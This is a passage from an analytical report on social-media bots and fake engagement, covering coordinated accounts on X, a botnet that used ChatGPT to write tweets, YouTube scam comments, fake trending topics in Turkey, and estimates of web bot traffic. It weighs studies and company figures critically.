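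These figures don't form a trend, because each has a different denominator. Links, for example, attract feeds that post nothing else. Nobody has used a comparable method to estimate the bot share of all retweets on Twitter in any of these years. Studies outside the English-speaking world have another problem. Mendoza, Providel and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network*, point out that much of the work on Spanish-language bots relies on classifiers trained on English accounts, which nobody has systematically tested in Spanish.

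### Twitter after Musk's purchase

Musk promised to "defeat the spam bots" when he bid for Twitter. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (*X under Musk's leadership*, 2025) looked for signs that he had done so by 9 June 2023, roughly the end of his time as chief executive. They collected English posts containing one of three common words ("thing", "any" or "tell") during randomly chosen five-minute periods each day. The sample was about 4.7 million posts from 3.1 million accounts.

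They identified coordinated accounts in three ways, all variants of the network method described earlier:

- *Hashtags.* Two accounts had used at least three identical hashtags in the same order. This found 4,846 accounts.
- *Reposts.* Two accounts with at least ten reposts each had reposted unusually similar sets of posts. This found 3,969.
- *Timing.* Two accounts with at least ten posts each had repeatedly been active in the same half-hour periods. This found 4,374.

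The last two measures depend heavily on where the researchers set the threshold. When they kept the most similar 0.5% of pairs, as earlier studies had, 76% of the accounts with at least ten reposts counted as coordinated. They thought this implausible, so they kept only the top 0.1%, which cut the share to 29%.

On all three measures, the coordinated accounts posted about as often after the purchase as before. The likes and reposts they received per post did not fall significantly either, and reposts rose for the hashtag group. This supports the paper's claim of "no reduction", but the comparison appears to include only accounts that posted both before and after the purchase. If so, it leaves out any bots that Twitter closed in between or that were created later, so it can't show whether the total number of bots changed.

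Some of the coordinated accounts may not have been deceptive. One group posted about a song by the South Korean band BTS, and the largest repost group campaigned about the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. But the largest hashtag group, which promoted World Cup content in Chinese attached to meaningless English phrases, looks like spam. The coordinated accounts also scored higher on Botometer than random ones, which Hickey and colleagues take as confirmation that they were inauthentic.

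They also compared the bot scores of 100 random accounts from before the purchase with those of 100 from after it, and found a significant increase. When they scored the accounts behind 100 random posts from each period, which gives more weight to busy accounts, the increase was not significant. They suggest that the number of active bots may have grown without bots producing a larger share of posts. With samples of 100, this is weak evidence of an increase. Posts tagged with the symbols of shares or cryptocurrencies, which spammers favour, had been declining before the purchase and rose after it, though changes in genuine interest could also explain that.

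The company cut off the researchers' access to data during the project, and their sample shrank from 25 minutes a day to five. The study ends before the 800 million suspensions of 2024, so it can't show whether the suspensions had any effect.

### Whether bots widen the audience

Shao and colleagues argue that bots help unreliable articles go viral. They examined 60,000 accounts that had shared the 1,000 most popular articles in their collection, and found that likely bots were most common in the first seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. Accounts with high bot scores also tended to mention or reply to users with many followers, apparently to get them to share the article. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets linking to the same false story about illegal votes. Humans retweeted likely bots almost as often as they retweeted other humans.

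The researchers also found that an article with twice as many bot tweets as another tended to have more than twice as many human tweets. They found no such relationship for articles by fact-checkers.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, attributed more of the spread to people. They studied about 126,000 cascades (unbroken chains of retweets) of fact-checked stories from 2006 to 2017. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The gap between true and false stories barely changed whether the researchers included or removed likely bots, and it remained when they excluded every cascade started by a bot.

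These findings conflict less than they seem to. If a true story gets 100 human retweets, a false one gets 170, and bots add a fifth to each, the totals become 120 and 204. The false story still gets 1.7 times as many, so bots would have spread both stories further without explaining any of the difference. Vosoughi and colleagues found that bots accelerated true and false news by about the same amount.

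Shao and colleagues object that the other study covered only stories that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate, and that it did not consider that bots can boost a tweet written by a human. The second objection matters more here because deleting a bot's retweet from the data doesn't delete the human retweets it may have prompted, so an analysis that excludes bots can still contain their effects.

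The same problem affects an analysis in which Shao and colleagues removed accounts from a network of 227,363 users to see how many retweets would disappear. Removing the accounts with the highest bot scores considerably reduced the spread of unreliable articles, although removing the most influential accounts, few of which were bots, reduced it more. The calculation only subtracts the retweets connected to each removed account, so it can't show whether people would have found the same articles some other way.

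Bots are poor at writing posts that spread. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2024) ranked accounts in several ways, using their behaviour in January and February 2020, then measured how many retweets of unreliable content their posts earned over the next eight months. Ranking by bot score was the worst way to predict which accounts would earn the most. Most of the retweets remained after removing the 2,000 accounts with the highest bot scores. Ten accounts chosen for their record of widely retweeted posts were responsible for more than 34% of the retweets. This method credits each retweet to the author of the original post, so it doesn't measure what bots contribute by retweeting other people.

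*Quantifying Bot Impact* (Bulat and Hilbert, 2025) reviews other reasons to doubt bots' influence. Some researchers have found that most bot content never gets beyond the bots' existing audience, and that verified accounts with large followings hold more central positions in discussions than bots do.

### Why correlation is not enough

Several processes could produce the pattern that Shao and colleagues found even if bots had no influence on people. A sensational story attracts both humans and bots. Many bots retweet anything that contains a given keyword, so they appear because a subject is already popular. Someone who pays for retweets may also choose posts that were already likely to spread.

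Even when bots share an article before people do, they may not have influenced those people, because software can respond to a new article within seconds while people take minutes to see it. A similar problem affects Li and colleagues' study of Extinction Rebellion. In most of the four bursts of tweeting they examined, the number of bot tweets helped to predict the number of human tweets shortly afterwards. They included major news outlets' activity in the model because news could prompt both bots and people to tweet, but the model can't account for every event that might do so.

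### Fake trends in Turkey

The clearest evidence that fake accounts can increase visibility comes from Twitter's list of trending topics. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019), in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, discovered that sellers in Turkey were putting topics on the list to order. The method took advantage of a flaw in Twitter's software:

1. Hundreds of accounts tweeted the chosen keyword within a few minutes, each adding a random string of dictionary words such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel".
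2. The accounts deleted these tweets, usually within ten minutes.
3. Twitter updated the list every five minutes and still counted the deleted tweets, so the keyword appeared as a trend.
4. Anyone who clicked on it found few or no earlier tweets, which gave the customer a good chance of appearing at the top.

The researchers confirmed that sellers were using ordinary people's accounts by signing up a test account for a "free followers" scheme that asked for its password. Over six months, somebody used the account to post 563 tweets of this kind. The sellers used both bots and hijacked profiles. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023), a follow-up, adds that they used the same accounts for many attacks.

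The random word strings made the attacks easy to recognise. In a 1% sample of all tweets, Elmas and colleagues found 32,895 attacked trends between June 2015 and September 2019, involving at least 108,000 accounts. They also recorded the trends list every five minutes for ten weeks in the summer of 2019. On an average day, attacks accounted for 47% of top-five trends and 27% of top-ten trends in Turkey, and about 20% of top-ten trends worldwide. The period included a rerun of the Istanbul mayoral election, when demand for attacks may have been unusually high, and the researchers could not confirm any such attacks in other countries.

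Objections about cause and effect are much weaker here. In about 91% of the attacked trends, tweets that the accounts soon deleted made up at least half of all tweets containing the keyword before it reached the list. Most of these keywords had no earlier popularity that could have attracted the bots. Attacked keywords typically trended about five minutes after the tweets, compared with 63 minutes for other trends. They stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for other trends that entered the list in the top ten.

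The researchers estimate that 95% of attacks using hashtags succeeded. The true rate may be lower, because their method could detect only attacks of roughly 400 tweets or more and would miss smaller ones that failed.

Bots could push a topic onto the trending list, but that did not guarantee that other people would join in. An advertisement for a café in the city of Samsun trended, but only the attacking accounts tweeted about it. A slogan meaning "Syrians Get Out!" also started as an attack, but it provoked a wide public argument.

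Elmas and colleagues reported the flaw to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. The attacks were still happening in February 2021.

### Bots and climate activists

Li and colleagues tried to measure how contact with bots changes people's behaviour. They took 303 human users who had replied to or quoted a bot during the Extinction Rebellion protests, and compared them with 184 similar users who had not. Both groups tweeted about the protests. The researchers tracked each user's tweets for 30 days before and after the contact, a design called difference-in-differences:

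effect = (change among exposed users) − (change among similar users).

If exposed users went from 2 tweets a day to 3 while unexposed users went from 2 to 2.4, the estimated effect would be 0.6 tweets a day. Subtracting the unexposed users' increase removes the influence of events that affected everyone, such as a large protest.

People tweeted more after contact with astroturfing bots, which imitate grassroots political supporters, with about one extra tweet for every two encounters. People who had contact with other kinds of bots tweeted less. In both cases their tweets became more negative, but their support for the protests did not change significantly. Li and colleagues conclude that bots damaged the mood of the discussion without reducing activists' engagement.

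This design accounts for more alternative explanations than a simple correlation does, but the users chose to reply to a bot, and someone who is about to become angrier may be more likely to do that. The method also assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, and their earlier sentiment trends only narrowly passed the usual test of that assumption (*p* = 0.076). The comparison users had probably also seen tweets from bots without replying. The study measured what people wrote after encountering a bot and did not test whether bot retweets brought any particular tweet to a larger audience.

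### What would show cause

The most direct test would be a randomised experiment. Researchers could take several thousand tweets, buy 100 retweets for each of a randomly chosen half, and count the human retweets that all the tweets received afterwards. Because the selection would be random, the two groups would be about equal in quality and news value.

The experiment would have to be large, because most tweets get hardly any retweets and a few get thousands. For a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference *d* between the averages of two groups, each group needs about

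*n* = 16*s*² / *d*²

tweets, where *s* is the standard deviation. In the general sample that Hickey and colleagues collected, posts averaged about two reposts before Musk's purchase. If the standard deviation were 10 and bots raised the average by a quarter, or half a retweet, each group would need 16 × 100 / 0.25 = 6,400 tweets. That would mean buying 640,000 retweets, which would cost about $17,000 at Surfshark's average price for X.

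Ethics is a bigger obstacle than money to an experiment with purchased retweets, because the tweets would have to interest real people, whom researchers deliberately keep out of test purchases. The experimenters would also have to distinguish later human retweets from any extra ones the sellers delivered.

Researchers could also use a natural experiment, without buying anything. Almost all the black-market retweet accounts described earlier went quiet within a day or so in August 2017, so their customers presumably lost a source of retweets for reasons unrelated to what they were posting. If human retweets of those customers' tweets fell at the same time, and retweets of similar accounts did not, the bots had probably been increasing human retweets. X could run the cleanest test by ignoring suspected bot reposts when it ranks a random half of posts, then comparing how many people saw each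 half.

### Facebook shares

No comparable studies exist for Facebook. Shao and colleagues expected the same kind of abuse there but noted that data on how posts spread are hard to get.

The evidence about Facebook shares comes from particular cases, such as the Riga centre's purchases and the Pages that promoted the Honduran president, so it doesn't show what proportion of all shares is fake.

The Twitter results may not apply to Facebook, where even the basic pattern of sharing may differ. Vosoughi and colleagues cite an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook in which true rumours received more shares on average than false ones, the opposite of what they would expect from Twitter. They attribute this partly to the study's smaller sample and its earlier date, before false news became more common.

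## Fake comments and replies

A fake like only raises a count, but a fake comment also adds text that everyone reading the thread can see. Scammers use this text to draw readers into a fraud, and political operators use it to argue. Investigators can compare it with other comments and search it for links and phone numbers. Google's LEAS program detected fake YouTube comments mainly by identifying accounts that commented on the same videos, but researchers outside the company have usually started with the text.

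### Scam bots on YouTube

Some YouTube bots post comments that contain nothing suspicious. The comment is friendly and relevant to the video, and the scam link sits on the commenter's channel page, which readers reach by clicking on the name. Na, Cho and Shin (2023), in *Evolving Bots*, call these accounts social scam bots and counted them in four steps:

1. *Collecting comments.* In August 2022 they took a marketing firm's list of the top 1,000 US creators and the 50 latest videos from each. Of these videos, 45,322 had comments. The researchers collected up to 1,000 comments per video, in YouTube's default "top comments" order, and up to ten replies to each. This produced 22.5 million comments from 12.5 million accounts.
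2. *Grouping similar ones.* Bots usually copied a popular comment or changed a few words of it. A language model trained on YouTube comments turned each comment into numbers that represent its meaning, and a second program grouped comments that were unusually close. Every account with a comment in a group became a suspect.
3. *Visiting the suspects.* Another program opened the suspects' channel pages, about 308,000 of them, and collected the web links. The researchers discarded well-known sites, and also any site that only one account promoted, since that was probably a personal page.
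4. *Confirming the scams.* They looked up the remaining 74 sites in fraud databases such as ScamAdviser and Google Safe Browsing, and confirmed 72 as scams. An account that advertised one of the 72 counted as a bot.

The study found 1,134 bots, which had commented on 14,380 videos, or 31.7% of the collection. The bots made up 0.009% of commenters and wrote at least 45,000 comments, about 0.2% of the total. Because videos in the collection averaged about 500 comments, bots could reach almost a third of them with this small share.

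Half of the bots commented on fewer than seven videos, while the busiest commented on 479. Fake dating sites were the most common scam and appeared on 28.8% of the videos. Sites offering free currency for games such as Roblox and Fortnite appeared on 4.9%, mostly gaming or animation videos.

The 31.7% figure is probably too high for YouTube as a whole, because channels with more subscribers attracted more bots and the sample contained only leading channels. Within the sample it is probably too low, because the method can't find bots that write original text and missed 18% of the comments that three reviewers had labelled as bot-like. That test also favoured the method, since the reviewers labelled only comments that a simpler program had already grouped. The confirmation step was less strict. One of the 72 "scams" is a group of 93 accounts whose links had stopped working after users complained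 to the link-shortening services, so their destination is unknown.

### Reaching the top of the comments

YouTube first loads about 20 comments on a computer, and 53% of the bots had at least one comment among them. The comments the bots copied were about two days old on average and had 18 times as many likes as a typical comment on the same video. The originals averaged 707 likes and the copies 27, but YouTube ranked the copy above the original in 9,650 cases. These figures somewhat overstate the bots' success, because the researchers collected only the top 1,000 comments on each video and would have missed any ranked lower.

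In one dating scam, somini.ga, 60 of the 63 bot accounts also replied to one another. Across all the scams, 99.6% of such replies were the first that the comment received. Somini.ga's comments reached the first 20 in about a quarter of the cases Na and colleagues recorded (1,210 of 4,780), compared with 16% for the largest campaign, whose accounts did not reply to each other. The researchers credit the replies for the difference. They may be right, but for a campaign with five accounts and no such replies, the figure was 18%. Bots may also have liked one another's comments, but the study recorded only how many likes each comment had, not who gave them.

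The researchers then checked the accounts every month from 30 October 2022 to 30 April 2023. YouTube closed 544 of the 1,134 (48%), so their half-life was roughly six months, counted from the start of monitoring. The accounts' full lifetimes were longer. YouTube closed 63% of the accounts that promoted game-currency scams, perhaps because it prioritizes protecting children. More than half of the bots used link-shortening services, which hide a suspicious address and make it easy to replace.

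Other scammers put their contact details in the comment itself. Li, Rahmati and Nikiforakis (2024), in *Like, Comment, Get Scammed*, recorded the comments on 20 YouTube channels every hour from October 2022 to March 2023, capturing many that were later deleted. They identified 206,306 of the 8.8 million comments (2.34%) as scams, posted by 10,541 accounts. The scammers avoided keyword filters by writing phone numbers in unusual characters that look like digits. Some copied the channel owner's name and picture. Others staged conversations in which several accounts recommended the same investment adviser within seconds.

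The 2.34% figure depends heavily on the choice of channels. Ten of the 20 covered finance, which the researchers expected to attract scammers, and these ten had 72% of the scam comments. Two gambling channels had only 303 scam comments between them. YouTube had closed 31% of the scammers' accounts by the end of the six months. The researchers also posed as victims in conversations with 50 scammers and used public cryptocurrency records to calculate that these 50 had stolen about $2 million.

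YouTube removes spam comments in bulk, but some creators still complain about them. Lon.TV's *my youtube channels comment section are infested by bots* (2025) describes dozens of cryptocurrency comments arriving together a day or two after a video became popular. A stricter moderation setting noticeably reduced these comments but did little against sexual spam. This is one channel's experience and doesn't show how common the problem is.

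### The fox8 network

Na and colleagues' method works because the bots copied other people's comments. They warned that bots would soon use language models to write original comments, which would not form groups. By then, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts was apparently already using ChatGPT to write tweets and replies (Yang and Menczer, 2023, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*). Yang and Menczer named the network "fox8" after one of the websites it promoted.

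Yang and Menczer found a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts through a mistake by its operators. ChatGPT often declined requests with the phrase "as an AI language model", and some bots posted these refusals as tweets. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, about three quarters were probably people sharing something ChatGPT had written. Many of the rest linked to the same three websites, which copied news articles and urged visitors to install suspicious software. All three sites were registered within two days in February 2023. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 linked to at least one of them, and these make up the network.

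Every known fox8 account had therefore posted the phrase at least once, and any member that never did is missing from the count. Refusals made up roughly 1% of the network's recent tweets. If each AI-written tweet has a 1% chance of being a refusal, an account that posts 100 of them will expose itself with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

If an operator filters out the phrase and misses only one refusal in 100, this falls to about 1%. The filter takes minutes to write, and an operator could also use a model that doesn't refuse. Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" for this reason, although a search that finds only careless operators can't measure how many careful ones exist.

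The accounts behaved much like the retweet sellers' bots, but they also wrote replies. On average, 38% of their tweets were retweets or quotes and 36% were replies. They followed, retweeted and replied to one another, and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Requests for harmful or hateful text led to about 81% of ChatGPT's refusals, but ChatGPT refuses such requests more often than others, so the share of hostile tweets in the network's total output is unknown.

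### Can software recognise AI-written comments?

Yang and Menczer tested several detection tools on the fox8 accounts. Botometer identified almost none of them, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, gave scores near zero even to tweets that contained ChatGPT's refusals. OpenAI's own detector did better. When the researchers averaged its scores over each account's tweets, it reached an F1 score of 0.84 on the 1,140 bots and an equal number of human accounts.

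They then applied the same threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts from May 2023, and the detector labelled 815 of them (41%) as bots. When they checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many were people who had posted one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60, well over the threshold of 52.7. Detectors have changed since 2023, but a two-word reply still contains very little text for any of them to analyse.

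The fox8 accounts were easier to identify by their behaviour. They followed each other in an unusually dense and even pattern and shared links to the same sites. The coordination methods described earlier use this kind of evidence. The operators of both this network and the YouTube scams needed to send readers somewhere, and the shared destination connected the accounts. A bot used only to make a politician look unpopular doesn't need to post a link, so one of the best clues is missing.

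### Replies under other people's posts

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to real users' posts about US elections. The accounts posed as conservatives and attacked Republicans in primaries and Democrats in general elections.

In the Riga centre's 2026 report, Cyabra, the Israeli company that had estimated for Musk how many Twitter accounts were fake, compared fake accounts from 2018 to 2023 with newer ones from X, Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte. It concluded that the older accounts mostly posted on their own pages and boosted each other, while the newer ones leave AI-written comments under posts by journalists, influencers and politicians. The newer accounts also use fewer hashtags, interact less with other fake accounts, and write comments that fit the post. A few well-placed comments can reach an influencer's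 whole audience.

The analysis does not report how many accounts it compared or its error rates, so it is better evidence that such accounts exist than that they have become typical. Its one detailed example is the discussion of Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025. Cyabra classed 22% of 3,622 profiles as inauthentic and called this far above the usual level, but did not state that level. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues present the case as an indication of a pattern, not a full assessment. Their own team did show how little labour is involved by building a system in which ChatGPT wrote posts and other software illustrated and published them on every platform in the test, with no human intervention after the initial setup.

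Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) attributes an October 2026 network of more than 1,000 X accounts to a Russian state-backed operation. Alethea sells protection against such campaigns. The accounts placed about 150,000 quote-posts in unrelated reply threads under politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. The quote-posts had no added text, so keyword searches missed them. By 10 October, X had removed about three quarters of the quote-posts by suspending accounts, and the posts they promoted drew little genuine engagement.

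### X's campaign against automated replies

X has announced several sweeps against reply bots, usually through posts by its head of product, Nikita Bier. In October 2025 it removed 1.7 million accounts that had flooded replies with spam, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s X cracks down on 1.7 million spam bots* (2025). The following April, Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026) quoted Bier as saying that X was suspending up to 208 bots a minute. That would be about 300,000 a day, far below the 2.2 million a day that X suspended for spam in 2024, so he was probably counting only some types of account.

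The 42,000 accounts that X removed in July 2026 are the clearest case involving AI, because Bier said they had used chatbots to automate replies. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collects his explanations. Most of the accounts posted commentary about AI to gain followers, hoping AI companies would pay them for promotion. Some spammers had used Grok, X's built-in chatbot, until X blocked the method. One had changed technique 40 times in six months. Bier said X now responded within 12 to 18 hours, and that 99.99% of spam on X had an economic motive.

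X did not say how it recognised a chatbot's replies or how many accounts it had wrongly removed. At least one user complained of being flagged as spam by mistake and got the account back about 12 hours later. The total also doesn't measure what share of replies were automated. Accounts that make up a tiny fraction of X's 600 million users could still be visible in a great many threads, as the YouTube bots were.

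X's payments to creators give people another reason to farm replies. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company now expels users from its revenue-sharing programme if they ask for engagement three or more times, for example by promising to follow everyone who replies. *80% of Crypto Is Bots* (Okoth, 2026) reports that in April Bier said no technology could fix spam under cryptocurrency posts and that bots drove 80% of crypto activity. Bier's 80% figure was a remark, not a published measurement.

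### "One in four replies" in Georgia

Cyabra estimated that, in Georgia's 2026 race for governor, as many as one in four replies on X came from inauthentic accounts during periods that included debate week. The Atlanta television station WSB-TV reported the estimate on 2 November, the day before the US midterm elections, in *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026).

The 25% is a peak, not an average for the campaign, and Cyabra may have picked the periods after seeing the data. The broadcaster doesn't report how many replies Cyabra examined or which posts they answered. The result would probably differ between replies to the candidates' own posts and replies to local news.

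This is also a share of replies, not of accounts. If inauthentic accounts replied ten times as often as others, they could write a quarter of the replies while making up only about 3% of the accounts.

Cyabra said that hundreds of the accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of each other and joining the same conversations, but thousands of real viewers do both during a televised debate. The error formula used earlier for Botometer shows how much wrongly flagging genuine replies could change the estimate. If Cyabra's system flagged 80% of the inauthentic replies and 10% of the genuine ones, a reading of 25% would mean a true share of about 21%. If it instead flagged 20% of the genuine ones, the true share would be about 8%. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts or whether they were in the United States. The accounts attacked both candidates, so their targets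 don't indicate who ran them.

Cyabra has published similar estimates for other events, including in its *Midterms 2022 Overview* and *US Elections Disinformation Tracker*. Zimmermann (2026) gives its figure for Election Day in *Inauthentic social media activity sought to sow distrust in midterms, report finds*.

| Discussion | What Cyabra counted | Inauthentic share |
|---|---|---|
| US midterms nationally, 2022 | activity in tweets | 1–3% |
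| Georgia's US Senate race, 2022 | activity in tweets | 6–9% |
| US presidential debate, 2024 | conversations on X | 18% |
| Russian drones in Poland, 2025 | profiles | 22% |
| Georgia's race for governor, 2026 | replies on X, at the peak | up to 25% |
| Five US races, Election Day 2026 | posts on X | 18.7% |

The threefold difference between the two Georgia rows may not reflect a real increase over the four years, because the units differ, only one of the figures is a peak, and Cyabra's methods may have changed in between.

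Cyabra sells fake-account detection, and its chief marketing officer explained the Georgia findings to WSB-TV. High estimates attract customers and news coverage, and candidates can use them too. *New report uncovers coordinated smear campaign involving more than 3,100 fake accounts*, from Tom Steyer's campaign, promoted a Cyabra analysis of the 2026 race for governor of California as independent evidence that fake accounts were boosting his rival Xavier Becerra. It named Becerra's campaign as one possible operator of the accounts. Cyabra's figure may still be close to the truth, but outsiders can't check it without the list of accounts or a test of the classifier on accounts of known origin.

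Even an accurate count would not measure the effect on voters. Renée DiResta, who studied foreign influence campaigns at Stanford University, says her team's rule was that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". She recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that some networks with alarming numbers of accounts had almost no audience.

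## Estimates of bot traffic on the web

The most widely quoted statistic about bots is that they produce about half of all internet traffic. It comes from companies that protect websites, and it counts requests to web servers, not accounts, likes or comments. News coverage often confuses the two. MediaCat's *Bots are getting through, claims Adalytics report* attributes at least 40% of web traffic to "fake users". SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) and TechRadar's *The challenge is no longer identifying bots* (2026) both connect such figures with the dead internet theory, the idea that bots have replaced most human activity online.

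### How Thales and Cloudflare count

A request is a message from a browser or other program asking a web server for something, such as a page or an image. Companies that protect websites or speed them up route requests to their customers' sites through their own machines, so they can classify each request as human or automated. No company sees all web traffic, and the analyst Rudy Yang told Fortune (2026) that there is no standard way to measure bot traffic.

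Imperva, a security company owned by the French group Thales, estimates bot traffic every year. According to its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), bots produced 53% of the traffic Thales observed in 2025, up from 51% the year before. Malicious bots produced 40% of all observed traffic and benign bots 13%. Imperva's software recognises bots partly by fingerprint, the combination of details that a visitor's browser and device reveal, and partly by behaviour, such as odd timing. The report does not explain how Thales combined its customers' traffic into one percentage or how often the software is wrong.

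Thales's estimate of bot traffic depends heavily on who its customers are. Humans produced 16% of the traffic to entertainment and arts sites and 73% of the traffic to gambling sites. Companies with a bot problem are also more likely to buy protection from bots. Social media is not among the 19 industries in Thales's breakdown.

The report describes a steady decline in human traffic, but its chart shows the human share rising from 54% in 2015 to 63% in 2019, then falling to 47% in 2025. The statement that bots make up about half of web traffic would therefore have been nearly as accurate in 2015.

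Cloudflare delivers and protects more than 20% of the web, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. It scores each request from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). Cloudflare's *Bot scores* explains that a request matching a database of known automated software scores 1. Machine learning produces most of the other scores from technical details of the request and the visitor's session, and a hidden script can detect browsers that no person is operating. Radar, the company's public statistics site, counts requests scoring 1 to 29 as bot traffic and those scoring 30 or more as human, according to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*. As with Botometer, a different threshold would change the share of traffic counted as bots.

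| Source | What it counts | Period | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales | traffic to its customers' sites | 2025 | 53% |
| Cloudflare | requests for web pages | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare | all requests | July–September 2026 | 35.5% |

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, cited the page figure in announcing that bots had "passed human traffic online for the first time" (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objected that the same website showed all traffic to be about two-thirds human. Affiverse points out that Cloudflare's chart is labelled as covering only requests for HTML, the text and structure of a web page. Both percentages can be right, but Prince claimed more than the page figure supports.

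The two differ because a person's browser requests the page and then the images, scripts and other files that go with it, while a crawler that only wants the text can skip them. Cloudflare's June figures show how large the effect is. Humans made 65.2% of all requests that month but only 42.5% of page requests, so for every page requested, humans made about

(65.2 / 34.8) ÷ (42.5 / 57.5) ≈ 2.5

times as many requests in total as bots.

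The words "for the first time" are doubtful too. TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025) reported that non-AI bots had already made about half of all page requests that year, more than humans did. Cloudflare may have changed its classification in between. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) tracks the data month by month, and some changes are visible there. On 24 September 2026 the bot share of all requests jumped by about two percentage points worldwide, with jumps in the United States, Germany and Singapore as well. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare had started classifying more requests as automated, since people and bots in unrelated countries are unlikely to change their habits overnight.

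### Requests are not people

If 100 people each load ten pages of a website and one crawler loads 1,000, the crawler makes half of the page requests but is one of 101 visitors. The table shows how the crawler's share of traffic depends on the unit of measurement. The fourth row assumes that people's browsers load three more files with each page. The last row assumes that the site's software wrongly counts each page the crawler loads as a new visit, which can happen if the crawler does not keep cookies.

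| Unit | 100 people | One crawler | Crawler's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Visits | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Page requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| All requests | 4,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Visits, if the site counts each crawled page as one | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

Prince gave a more extreme example in TechCrunch's *Online bot traffic will exceed human traffic by 2027, Cloudflare CEO says*. He said a person shopping for a camera might look at five websites, while a program doing the same job may visit 1,000 times as many. At that rate, if one shopper in 1,000 used such a program, programs would make about half of all visits to camera sites, even though they were all working for human shoppers.

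Much bot traffic also comes from places with many data centres. In one week of June 2026, bots made 76.6% of the requests from Singapore, which has many data centres, and 11.8% of those from Mexico, according to TechnologyChecker. Virginia, another data-centre hub, accounts for 27% of bot traffic in the United States (PPC Land, 2026).

### Crawlers, agents and malicious bots

Much of this automated traffic comes from bots that openly identify themselves. Search engines send crawlers to index pages, and AI companies send them to collect text for training their models. Cloudflare keeps a list of "verified" bots, which identify themselves and follow its guidelines. Google ran 27% of the requests from these bots in the third quarter of 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook, came second with 17%, making it one of the largest bot operators on the web, but its crawlers read other people's sites and do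 not add likes.

Agents are programs that carry out a task for a particular user, such as comparing prices. A simpler kind, which Thales calls a fetcher, retrieves a page when somebody asks a chatbot a question. Prince attributed the growth in bot traffic to agents, but other data suggest that they are still a small part of it. TechnologyChecker found that in the third quarter of 2026, 48% of the AI crawling that Cloudflare classifies by purpose was for training, and under 4% was in response to a user's action. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports that the security company Human Security also found that agent traffic was growing very fast in 2025 but was still a tiny percentage of the total. Cloudflare's finance chief has predicted that humans will become "a rounding error" on the internet. He added that all his earlier forecasts had been wrong, though Search Engine Journal (2026)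 notes that most had been too low.

Thales defines malicious bots as those that extract data, commit fraud or disrupt services, such as programs that test stolen passwords or buy up concert tickets for resale. It puts them at three quarters of all bot traffic, but the category depends on the site owner's point of view, since a program that copies a shop's prices is a nuisance to the shop and useful to its rivals. Bots can also identify themselves falsely. DataDome (2026), which sells bot protection, counted 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta's AI crawler. Such requests were a small share of the total, and even the crawler with the highest rate of impersonation had under 2.4% fraudulent requests.

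The companies that publish these figures profit from concern about bots. Thales's report recommends Imperva's bot protection by name, and Cloudflare sells tools that let publishers block AI crawlers or charge them for access. But Cloudflare's data are more useful than Thales's because anyone can look them up. Critics did so and found the all-requests figure that Prince had left out.

### Why web traffic says little about likes

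Cloudflare's 57.5% figure covers only requests for HTML pages. A like would not be counted even if it passed through Cloudflare's network, because it normally reaches the platform as a short data message from an app or a page that is already open. Most automated requests only read content, which requires no account if the page is public, but a program needs an account to like a post, and the platform can close that account.

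Estimates of bot traffic are more relevant to views than to likes, comments or shares, because some platforms count views from people who are not signed in. About 41% of the malicious bot traffic that Thales recorded in 2025 was disguised as coming from the Chrome browser, so a platform that relied on the browser a visitor reports would count many bots as people. Neither Thales nor Cloudflare publishes a figure for YouTube or X, so these estimates don't show how many views on either platform are fake.

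### Clicks from X during the Super Bowl

One widely reported estimate concerns visitors who came from a social platform. CHEQ, a company that sells protection against fake visitors, gave its data to Mashable, which published *The majority of traffic from Elon Musk's X may have been fake* (2024). From 9 to 11 February 2024, the weekend of the Super Bowl, the websites of CHEQ's 15,000 clients received 144,000 visits from X, and CHEQ classified 75.85% of them as fake. The blog Balloon Juice (2024) quotes Mashable's comparison figures. The last column here is the product of the two before it.

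| Visits from | Period | Visits | Share classed as fake | Fake visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Super Bowl weekend | 144,000 | 75.85% | 109,000 |
| Facebook | Super Bowl weekend | 8.1 million | 2.01% | 163,000 |
| Instagram | Super Bowl weekend | 68,700 | 0.73% | 500 |
| X | January 2024 | 759,000 | 31.82% | 242,000 |

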